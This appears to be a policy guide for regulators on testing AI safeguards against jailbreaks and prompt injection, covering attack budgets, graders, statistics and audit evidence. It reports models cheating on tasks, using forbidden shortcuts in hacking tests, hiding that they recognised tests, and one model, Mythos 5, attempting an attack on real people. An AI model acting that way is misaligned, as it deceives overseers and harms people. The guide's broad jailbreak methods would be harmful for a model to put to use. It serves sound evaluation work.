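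On a standard set of tasks for agents, two defences that rely on clearer instructions to the model let through as few as 1 per cent of the fixed attacks but more than 95 per cent of the adaptive ones. Another defence, which trains the model on examples of attacks, let through 2 per cent of the fixed attacks and 96 per cent of the adaptive ones. The most resistant of four separate filters let through 71 per cent of the adaptive attacks.

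Fixed sets of attacks make a defence look stronger than it is, partly because its designers have often used the same attacks, or similar ones, to build it. A low attack success rate may then show only that the defence stops attacks its designers already knew about.

More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. On a selected group of tasks, they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. A purely automated test will therefore probably miss some weaknesses, though the result doesn't show that people are more cost-effective attackers, because hundreds of people had more chances than one program.

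The study tested whether these defences could fail at all, not how much effort it takes to break them. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work and allowed it plenty of computing power. A fraudster with only a couple of days to try might be much less successful, and the researchers consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from nine sources, most of them about image classifiers. In one, researchers re-tested more than 50 defended models with a standard group of attacks and found lower accuracy under attack in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. Later work showed that new attacks could change the rankings this group had produced. In Talluri's own tests, leading image models were 23.5 percentage points less robust to the worst type of attack than they were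 on average across types. The synthesis has a single author, who chose the sources and uses them to justify a new testing tool, so it is weaker evidence than the re-testing by Nasr and colleagues. But because attackers will use whatever works best, regulators should ask for the worst result as well as the average.

A sensible specification starts with a fixed set of attacks, which takes little effort to run and catches known problems. It then gives testers time to study the product's specific defence, change their approach after each failure and do some of the work by hand. If their report could equally describe any other product, they probably skipped the second stage.

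### The attacker's budget

A test that gives an agent too few tokens (the fragments of text that models process) can understate what the agent can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, varied how many tokens an agent could use before the test ended. Agents solved about 8 per cent of one set of hacking tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model could complete a simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million.

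Leading models could also complete longer hacking tasks when they were allowed more tokens. At an 80 per cent success rate, they could complete tasks that take a skilled person about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a score is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats it as a lower bound on the model's ability.

The same applies to attackers, especially automated ones, which are often AI systems that do better with more computing power. However, AISI found that extra computing power helped most where an agent could check its own work, and did little on a set of health questions. Someone trying to trick an agent into paying a refund can see whether the money arrives, so persistence is likely to help. A novice asking about a pathogen may not be able to tell a good answer from a wrong one, so they would waste some of the extra attempts.

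A budget can limit hours, money or attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting calls to the target model, because every outside attack needs them and testers can count them exactly. The number of calls also matters because companies tend to notice accounts that send many hostile requests. The paper compares 11 attacks on this basis. After five calls to one small model, a method that uses a second AI system to plan the attack had succeeded on 60.5 per cent of requests, and a method that makes random changes on 43.5 per cent. After 100 calls the random method was ahead, by 96.0 to 91.5 per cent. Counting calls leaves out the attacker's own planning, which can be expensive, so testers should also record hours and computing costs.

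Large budgets are expensive to test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predicted success rates after 1,000 attempts from results after 100, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Their formula is:

success after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

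The testers estimate α from their results. It describes how quickly the share of requests on which attackers have not yet succeeded falls as they make more attempts. If attackers succeed on 60 per cent of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, they will succeed on about 84 per cent within 1,000. The formula assumes that the attacker keeps using the same method, so it can't predict the effect of a better one.

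*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that an ordinary success rate counts an attack that works first time the same as one that uses its entire budget. *TRACE* (2026) instead divides the average effort per request by the success rate. If attackers make an average of 40 attempts per request and succeed on 20 per cent of requests, each success takes 200 attempts. If a success takes only two attempts without the safeguards, the safeguards have multiplied the effort by 100. This figure is useful to a regulator, but it can't be calculated when every attack fails, and it overstates the effort needed when people share a universal jailbreak.

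The specification should call for results at several budgets, whatever unit the budgets are measured in. If the last increase in budget still produced new successes, the testers stopped too early. A plateau is more reassuring, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the test's own rules can also cause one. This could happen if the rules prevent testers from building on earlier attempts.

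### The exact version and settings

Testers need the version that customers will use. Their report should record the model, its hidden instructions, filters, tools and permissions, and the test dates.

Minor settings can also affect the results. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so they may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak, and it refused them all. They then sent each request 100 times, with the randomness at a common default setting. An AI grader judged that the model had answered half the requests at least once, though some responses were incoherent or off topic. Developers sometimes switch the randomness off to make results repeatable, which can hide this weakness. It is normally better to test with the setting customers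 get.

A faulty set-up can also make a product look secure. AISI once ran a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. In a safeguard test, a control run will catch most such mistakes. Testers attack a copy with the safeguards off, and if those attacks also fail, the test can't show whether the safeguards work.

### What counts as success, and who decides

The choice of grader can decide the result. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three open-weight models and graded the responses in three ways. One attack, which relied on translation, had a success rate of 96.0 per cent when graded by a program that looked for common refusal phrases, 62.7 per cent when graded by a trained classifier, and 2.7 per cent when graded by an AI with detailed instructions. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into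 English.

No grader was always the strictest. For another attack, the classifier found a success rate of zero and the AI grader found 37.3 per cent. People did not label every response, so each grader's error rate is unknown.

A grader can also make one product look safer than another when both are equally safe. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that attackers beat exactly half the time and a grader that is right in 80 per cent of cases for both. If the grader catches 90 per cent of the successful attacks on the first system but wrongly counts 30 per cent of the failed ones as successes, the measured success rate will be 60 per cent. If those figures are 76 and 16 per cent for the second system, its measured rate will be 46 per cent. In practice, researchers have found that graders often mistook one Claude model's safe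 responses for harmful ones. Developers should therefore report the grader's error rates separately for each product.

Where possible, a successful attack should be defined by an event that ordinary software records, such as a payment or a deleted file. When the harm is in the text of an answer, people who know the subject should check a sample of the grades. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, because attacks can fool an AI grader as well as the model being tested.

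If AI agents carry out the attacks, someone also needs to review how they succeeded. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in a set of hacking tests used shortcuts or forbidden actions. A grader that checks only the final answer could count results obtained this way as real successes.

Sometimes the test requests are flawed. In one large comparison of jailbreaks, models complied with 31 to 52 per cent of 160 "harmful" requests without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke the company policy it was supposed to break. When models comply this often without a jailbreak, testers should check the requests before they conclude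 that the models are at fault.

### Comparing results from different tests

These choices make most published success rates hard to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the problem to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, which nobody in medicine would do. One study reported 89 per cent success for its own jailbreak method and 31 per cent for an older one, but it gave the new method the best of 392 responses to each request and the old method a single response. With 392 attempts, even a method that works 1 per cent of the time will almost always succeed at least once.

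Repeated attempts may explain much of the apparent effectiveness of jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 each unaltered question 50 times, with the randomness turned up, and got at least one success on 83 per cent of the questions. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier comparison scored 88 per cent against the same model, though with a slightly different grader.

The ranking of attacks can also change with the test settings. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack led another by 32 percentage points, then trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed the number of attempts and how one of the attacks searched. They used only 50 requests and three fairly small models and did not test for statistical significance, so the exact figures matter less than the reversal.

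If a developer claims a lower attack success rate than a competitor's, a regulator should ask whether both tests used the same requests, number of attempts, settings and grader. If they didn't, the comparison is nearly worthless, even if both figures are accurate. The simplest solution is to have one tester attack all the products under the same conditions, as FAR.AI did. Developers should also have to keep every response so that a regulator can grade them again, because the responses can't be reconstructed from a percentage.

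### When a model recognises the test

Leading models can often detect when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy research organisation IAPS, reports that AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Testers therefore can't rely on a model's output to show whether it has recognised a test.

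A model's ability to detect that it is being tested is usually a modest problem for tests of whether outsiders can break a safeguard. A jailbreak that works in the test is evidence of a weakness whether or not the model detected the test, and separate filters and payment limits work the same way in either case. A model might refuse more often when it detects signs of a test, but testers can reduce this by making their requests look like ordinary traffic.

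Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters far more when the test measures the model's own conduct, such as whether it cheats or exceeds its permissions without being asked to. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could pass by cheating. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 per cent). The researcher spent a couple of days on this work and calls it "very tentative", but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's could turn a fail into a pass.

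Being in a test can make a model look worse as well as better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and true and false explanations moved them in opposite directions. A regulator therefore can't just mark every score down by a fixed amount.

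The specification for a conduct test should require runs with and without signs that the model is being tested, and a comparison with records of real use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for leaving this out. Anthropic reported that the model's recognition of a test appeared to shape a choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits because each method has gaps.

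A developer may try to excuse bad conduct by saying the model thought it was in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines that model's attempted attack on real people during AISI's July 2026 cyber tests. In re-creations of the test, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends counting such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, and regulators should probably do the same.

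### When to test again

Owotogbe and colleagues note that evidence about robustness can go out of date when the model, its data or the conditions of use change. The practitioners they surveyed also pointed to changes in components that someone else controls. For example, the company that supplies a shop's model may release an update even though the shop has changed nothing in its own software.

A new model, a new tool or permission, or a new type of attack should usually trigger a full test. After a smaller change, such as an adjustment to a filter, testers can instead rerun every attack that has ever worked on the product. A fixed set of attacks suits this purpose because the aim is to check whether an old weakness has returned. The specification should also set an expiry date for test results, since attackers improve even when the product stays the same.

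The regulator can check whether the version in the test report matches the one customers are using. If it doesn't, or if the developer has classed every change for a year as minor, the triggers aren't working.

### A sample specification for a refund agent

This example is for an imaginary online shop whose agent reads customers' messages and can refund up to £50 without an employee's approval. The testers' budget is £10,000, which covers 80 hours at £100 an hour and £2,000 of computing. A gang with a reliable method would recover that sum after 200 fraudulent refunds, so making the method hard to find isn't enough. The pass mark also limits how often a method may work once found. At two successes in 100 attempts, each attempt earns the gang an average of £1, probably less than it costs to set up the account and order. A regulator would need to adjust these figures to the shop's real losses.

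| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within the stated budget, an outsider cannot get the agent to pay refunds that the shop's written policy forbids, beyond the limits in the pass mark. |
| Attackers | A dishonest customer who can open new accounts, and a stranger who can put text where the agent will read it, such as a product review. Both know how the defences work. Neither has an employee's access. |
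| Budget | Two experienced testers for 80 hours in total, £2,000 of computing and 10,000 messages to the agent. Report results after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 messages. |
| Attacks | A fixed set of known attacks, then attacks adapted to this product. Testers spend at least half their hours working by hand. |
| Version | An exact copy of the live service, including the model, instructions, filters, tools, refund limits and randomness setting. The developer changes nothing during the test. |
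| Test data | Invented customers and orders that resemble real ones, with no real money. Testers mix attacks with ordinary requests and leave out any mention of a test. |
| Control run | Testers confirm that their attacks work on a copy with the safeguards off. |
| Success | The payment system records a refund that the policy forbids. Testers report separately any case where the agent promises such a refund but does not pay it. |
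| Grading | Software compares payments with the policy. Two people from outside the company check every disputed case and 200 others chosen at random. |
| Pass mark | No refund above £50 without an employee's approval. No method works more than twice in 100 repeat attempts on new accounts. The agent handles at least 95 per cent of 500 legitimate requests correctly. |
| Full retest | After a new model, tool or refund limit, a new type of attack, or a fraud that got past the agent, and in any case after 12 months. |
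| Partial retest | After any other change to the instructions or filters, testers rerun all attacks that have worked before. |
| Records | The developer keeps every message, response and payment record from the test, including failed attacks, until the next full test. |

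## How much a test result proves

Under the sample specification, the refund agent passes if no method works more than twice in 100 repeat attempts. If a method works exactly twice, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. At 7 per cent, each attempt would earn the gang an average of £3.50, compared with £1 at 2 per cent, and the fraud might be profitable after all. A regulator can check most claims about test results with a few short calculations like this one, but each depends on an assumption that may not hold for attackers.

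### Repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, even though the developer can truthfully report that its product blocks 99.9 per cent of attempts.

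The formula goes wrong when some requests are much easier than others. Suppose a test of 100 forbidden requests finds an average success rate of 1 per cent. If every request has a 1 per cent chance of working each time it is sent, an attacker who repeats any one of them 1,000 times will almost certainly get an answer. But if one request always works and the other 99 never do, repeating any of those 99 will not help. Testers should therefore repeat each request many times and report the results for each one.

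*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. With randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests. With it switched on and 10,000 answers collected per request, Llama complied at least once with 74.0 per cent of the requests and Qwen with 63.9 per cent. Two models that scored the same on one try therefore differed by about ten percentage points over repeated tries.

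An AI grader produced these figures, and at this scale even a tiny error rate matters. If a grader wrongly marks one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63 per cent of requests answered 10,000 times each will show at least one false success. A person should read the rare successes before a regulator relies on them.

Feng and colleagues show why measuring each request's success rate over 100 attempts and putting it into the formula usually gives too low an answer. A request that never succeeds in 100 attempts gets a rate of zero, but its true rate might be 0.5 per cent, which means near-certain success over 1,000 attempts. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, this approach predicted success on 77 per cent of requests after 1,000 attempts. Their own method, which allows for differences between requests, predicted 89 per cent, and the true figure was 93 per cent.

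The same method can estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on 95 per cent of requests. In three examples, its estimates were within 4, 12 and 19 per cent of the true number, which is accurate enough to help set a minimum-effort rule. The results apply only to the kind of requests tested.

### Tests with no successes

If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. So if an attack fails in all 300 trials, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its success rate is below 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 trials without a success.

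Regulatory guidance already tells drug companies to use the rule of three for side effects that did not appear in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Thoroughness matters just as much in AI testing. If a grader notices only half of the successful attacks, 300 apparently clean trials support an upper limit of 2 per cent on the attack success rate, instead of 1 per cent.

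The limit is a ceiling on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A product that withstands all 30 attacks in a test has a ceiling of about 10 per cent, while one that fails against three of 300 has a ceiling of about 2.9 per cent. A regulator who looked only at the number of failures would prefer the first product, even though the evidence for it is weaker.

The ceiling also depends on the confidence level. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, at the 99 per cent level. At that level, 300 clean trials give a ceiling of about 1.8 per cent. In the paper's example, a model gave no harmful answers to a prompt at one randomness setting and four harmful answers at a higher setting, so a ceiling calculated for one setting doesn't apply to another.

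The rule of three assumes independent trials. If testers make ten slight variations of each of 30 attacks, the 300 results may contain little more information than 30 would, and the upper limit on the attack success rate rises from 1 per cent towards 10 per cent. The test report should therefore give the number of distinct attacks as well as the total.

### Hours without a bypass

Red teams often report hours instead of trials, much as drug-safety analysts may count patient-years instead of patients. For patient-years, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur at a steady average rate. The arithmetic is nearly the same as for trials, so if a team finds no bypass in 1,000 hours, the upper limit on the bypass rate is about 3 per 1,000 hours.

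That limit allows up to 30 bypasses in 10,000 hours of real attack, which 250 people could do in a 40-hour week. It also allows a first bypass after an average of 333 hours, which would cost about £33,000 at £100 an hour. So 1,000 hours of testing without a bypass can't show that a bypass costs more than that.

The weak point is the assumption that the rate stays steady. Testers learn as they go, so a team that spends its first 900 hours getting to know the product may spend only 100 hours seriously attacking it. Based on those 100 hours alone, the limit is 3 per 100 hours, ten times as high. The rate can also jump after the test if someone publishes a new attack method.

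### Why attackers do better than the limits suggest

These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past a filter every time. A tester who tries 300 random wordings has a 97 per cent chance of finding nothing, and would correctly report that fewer than 1 per cent of such wordings work. But an attacker who finds the wording that works will keep using it and succeed every time. Adaptive attacks further widen this gap between the test result and the attacker's success rate.

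Even innocent changes of wording can have a large effect. Angell and colleagues had another AI system write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective. On one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28 per cent with the most successful paraphrase. A typical paraphrase would have less effect on a commercial product, because this one was the most successful of 25 and the models had no outside filters, but attackers also look for the wording that works best.

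*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often random prompts make a model produce extremely long or repetitive answers, which can be costly for the company running it. The method keeps the prompts that produce the most extreme answers in each round, generates similar prompts whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeats. If one prompt in ten survives each of three rounds, the final group represents one in 1,000 of the original prompts. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the estimated probabilities changed substantially with the way the researchers generated the prompts, and the paper presents them as "controlled reference measures", not as estimates of how often such answers occur in actual use.

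### Conclusions a test can support

Comparisons between products under equal effort can still be sound, but only if the sample is large enough. If attackers succeed in 30 of 300 attempts against one product and 45 of 300 against another, the difference is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.3 points, so it could be chance. With 1,200 attempts on each, the margin falls to about 2.6 points, and the same difference is unlikely to be chance. FAR.AI found 385 successful combinations against Grok 4.5 and none against Claude Fable 5, out of the same 500. That gap is far too large to be chance, but it could shrink or reverse with a different kind of attack.

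Tests can also show a trend over time, but attackers improve as well as products. If attacks succeed more often this year than last, the product may have got worse or the testers may have got better. Running this year's attacks on last year's version, if the developer still has it, separates the two effects.

Tests are best at disproving strong claims. One confirmed jailbreak refutes the claim that a model "cannot be jailbroken", and Chouldechova and colleagues accept red-teaming as this kind of "existence proof", though they object to most comparisons of success rates. Small tests can also refute numerical claims. Suppose a developer claims that attacks succeed less than 0.1 per cent of the time, and testers succeed three times in 300 random trials. If the claim were true, three or more successes would occur in less than 0.4 per cent of such tests. Supporting the claim would have taken 3,000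 trials with no successes.

Testers with access to a model's internal probabilities can sometimes establish a minimum probability that it will answer a prompt harmfully. Nazeri and colleagues search through the possible answers and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. The true probability cannot be lower than this total, because any harmful answers they missed could only raise it. The guarantee covers one prompt at a time and assumes that the grader labels the answers correctly. For a regulator that can demand access to a model's weights, as the European Commission can, this is a practical way to catch a developer that overstates its model's safety.

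### False alarms

A filter that catches 99 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate ones blocks about ten legitimate requests for each malicious one when one request in 1,000 is malicious. The rarer attacks are, the worse this ratio gets. If only 100 requests in 10 million are malicious, the same filter produces these results:

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
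| Requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | 99,999 |
| Let through | 1 | 9,899,901 |

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If an employee needs two minutes to check each alarm, the company will spend more than 3,300 hours finding 99 malicious requests. Automatically banning people after one alarm would be worse, because the company would lose most of its regular users. A legitimate customer who sends 100 requests has about a 63 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

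The weakest assumption is the number of malicious requests, which nobody knows exactly. If there were 100,000 instead of 100, half of the same filter's alarms would be real. A developer's figures from a test in which half the requests were malicious will therefore look much better than the filter's results in use.

If only 100 requests are malicious, the filter can wrongly flag no more than about one legitimate request in 100,000 for half its alarms to be real. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 300,000 legitimate requests without a single false alarm. A second filter can help. If it also catches 99 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the first filter's false alarms, about 1,000 false alarms remain alongside 98 real ones. But if both filters make the same mistakes, such as flagging the same biology lecture, the second removes far fewer false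 alarms.

### How to state uncertainty

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that error bars were "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer tests of language models, and explained how to calculate them. In February 2026, the US agency NIST announced a publication on statistical methods in *New Report*, which warns that common ways of reporting results can rest on unstated assumptions, mix up different meanings of performance and misstate uncertainty. ExecutiveGov reports that separate draft US government guidance asks testers to publish confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claiming more than the test covered.

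ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* explains a distinction in the NIST publication that is especially useful to regulators, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across a wider population of similar ones. If a product resists 285 of 300 attacks, its success rate on that test is exactly 95 per cent. For other attacks of the same kind, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, but no margin can be calculated for a kind of attack that nobody has invented yet.

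In NIST's tests on 22 leading language models and three standard benchmarks, its statistical models measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods. But benchmark questions don't change to exploit a model's weaknesses, so NIST's guidance will help more with sampling error than with adaptive attackers.

The definition of failure can matter more than the margin of error. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts incidents under three definitions by multiplying the measured failure rate by the expected number of requests. The narrowest definition counts only harmful answers, the second adds failures to refuse, and the third also adds gibberish. Non-refusals made up 14.14 per cent of one Gemma model's responses, so counting them would add about 141,000 incidents per million similar requests. Because the prompts were chosen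 to test safety, applying that rate to a company's ordinary traffic would greatly exaggerate the problem.

### From small tests to millions of users

A behaviour too rare to appear in a test can still happen every day in a popular product. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate such risks without running millions of tests.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that each test query will produce the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the risk of rare floods, suggests that the highest score should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They extend this line to forecast the highest score for a larger number of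 queries.

Researchers in one study used 900 queries to forecast how likely the most dangerous of 90,000 queries was to produce a harmful answer, and 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to test further but too rough for a pass mark, since a forecast of 1 per cent could mean a true probability anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Most of the forecasts also used the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a stand-in for all harmful answers. The method assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, so it does not account for attackers who adapt.

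Angell and colleagues offer a better way to measure the probabilities used in such forecasts. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves often, sample its answers, and correct for the alteration. For example, if 200 of 500 answers from the altered copy are harmful, and the original was 1,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the original's rate is about 0.04 per cent. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original directly. But it requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

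Developers can also replay real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing an old model's last reply from past conversations, having the new model write a replacement, and counting how often it misbehaves. Across several GPT-5 releases, the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. This is stronger evidence than most forecasts offer because OpenAI could compare its predictions with what happened after release, and it registered those for GPT-5.4 in advance.

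The method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles 2 billion messages a day, a problem slightly rarer than that could occur almost 10,000 times daily. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI says red-teaming is still necessary for such rare failures.

Outside auditors could do something similar with public data. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection with five of its models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. A regulator could use this as an inexpensive check on a developer's figures for ordinary misbehaviour, as long as it treats differences of less than about threefold as noise.

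Finding examples of rare behaviour is still difficult. *PosteriorBench* (November 2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples and reports that no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling the model until it misbehaves and then training a copy on those examples. For the rarest failures, the sampling may take too much computation to be practical.

### Reading "blocked in 99 per cent of cases"

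If the same attacks succeeded 60 per cent of the time before a filter was added and 1 per cent afterwards, the filter stops most of those attacks. Testing more cases gives a more precise estimate of the share it blocks. If the filter blocked 99 out of 100, the true blocking rate could plausibly be as low as 94.6 per cent. If it blocked 9,900 out of 10,000, the true rate is probably between 98.8 and 99.2 per cent.

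A regulator also needs to know what a "case" was. It could be a message, a forbidden request, a type of attack or, as with Anthropic's figure for the Fable 5 filter, one reported technique. The same 99 per cent can mean very different things for someone with 100 attempts:

| What the remaining 1 per cent consists of | What an attacker can achieve in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Random lapses, equally likely on every attempt | A 63 per cent chance of at least one success |
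| One forbidden request in 100 that always gets an answer | Nothing, unless they want that particular answer |
| One wording in 100 that always works, on any request | A 63 per cent chance of finding it by random search, then success every time |

The percentage doesn't show how many legitimate requests the filter blocked, how much harm the successful attacks could do, or how the product would handle a new attack method. A developer can answer the first two questions from its test records. It should also give regulators the full record of every failure, because 100 failures that share one wording are a single jailbreak that anyone can copy.

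## Who should test and what evidence developers should submit

Even when a developer submits its full record of failures, it has chosen the attackers, their budget and the grader. Outsiders can supply stronger evidence, but it costs more, and few products justify the most expensive kind. A regulator can rank the options from weakest, the developer's own word, to strongest, testing by a government body, and decide in advance the minimum level for each type of product.

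### The ladder of evidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates, "with very high uncertainty", what outside audits of leading AI companies would cost. Some of its co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems, so they have an interest in more auditing. The table uses the paper's figures for outside testing. The £10,000 is the budget for testing the imaginary refund agent.

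| Evidence | Likely cost | Conflict of interest | What it can reveal | When a regulator could demand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement | Almost nothing | The developer judges itself | What the developer will answer for | Always; enough alone only where mistakes are cheap and reversible |
| Developer's documented tests | From about £10,000 for a simple agent | The developer picks the tests and testers | Known weaknesses, and gaps in the testing | Products that handle money or personal data |
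| Review by a paid outside firm | $300,000 to $600,000 for a leading model, less for simpler products | The firm wants to be hired again | Obvious flaws, and conflicts between policies and paperwork | Credit or medical decisions; all leading general-purpose models |
| Independent testing with deep access | $1 million or more, up to several million a year | Smaller if someone else pays | Careless practice, selective reporting, weaknesses hidden by filters | Models that could seriously help with weapons or major cyberattacks if the safeguards failed |
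| Government testing | Public money, plus the developer's staff time | Political interests, and reliance on the company's cooperation | Dangers that testers can judge only with secret information | The same models, where national security is at stake |

A signed statement is weak evidence, but an authority can take enforcement action if the statement turns out to be false. That is probably enough for a restaurant's booking assistant, which can do little harm beyond losing a reservation.

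Documented tests are more informative if the developer also discloses the choices behind them. Martino Lena points out that when GPT-6 Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could do the task. This choice was cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it. A developer that counted refusals as failures would make the same model look less dangerous. Developers should also list every test they started, including those they abandoned. If a weak product has a 30 per cent chance of passing any one test, a developer that runs five independent tests and submits the best result has an 83 per cent chance of submitting a pass.

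A paid firm that spends a few weeks on a leading model can find obvious faults. But Brundage and colleagues expect such a firm to take the developer's statements largely at face value, and to miss both deliberate concealment and abilities that take skill to draw out. A firm can also review a developer's documents without attacking its systems. GovAI's *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* discusses having outsiders assess whether a developer follows its own safety framework. In California, where developers must follow the frameworks they publish, such a review could help the attorney general spot a breach.

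The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments can help confirm safety claims and add expertise, and describes how its members carry them out "where appropriate". The regulator should decide when they are appropriate, because if companies decide, those with the weakest evidence will probably use outside assessments least often.

Testers with deep access work for months and rerun a sample of the developer's own tests to check the results. They can catch a developer that reported only its best figures, but they still assume that it isn't deceiving them. Ruling out deception would take continuous monitoring of everything the company trains and runs, which Brundage and colleagues don't consider feasible yet. They recommend a review of a few weeks as the minimum for all leading models, and the months-long review as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.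 That seems a reasonable starting point, though it would make sense to demand deep access sooner where a model has a dangerous ability and only its safeguards protect the public.

Government and private testers have different strengths. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can keep enough specialists or match the pace of new models. They propose that private auditors do most of the work, while public bodies accredit them and punish negligence, as in financial auditing. Government testers can use secret information about weapons and have no client to please, but in Britain and the United States they need companies' permission to test. Accredited firms could sensibly do the routine testing, while the government tests for weapons-related misuse and repeats a sample of the firms' work.

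### What each level of access adds

Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish black-box access (sending queries and reading the answers), white-box access (the model's weights and intermediate calculations) and "outside-the-box" access (code, documents and internal test results). Safeguard testers also need a version of the product with the safeguards switched off.

Testers who can only send queries learn what a customer could achieve, but when an attack fails, they often can't tell whether the model refused, a filter blocked the answer, or the model didn't know it. Outsiders should still do some testing through ordinary accounts. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the research organisation Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously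 when the user seemed to work for an AI company. A developer's own staff may therefore see slightly better behaviour than customers do.

With the safeguards off, testers can measure what an attacker would gain by getting past them and examine each layer of defence separately. The best evidence that this helps comes from work by the UK's AISI and America's CAISI with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarises what the two companies reported. With help that included versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent without guardrails, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the systems' biological safeguards. In response, OpenAI changed its products, its policy enforcement and the training of its filters.

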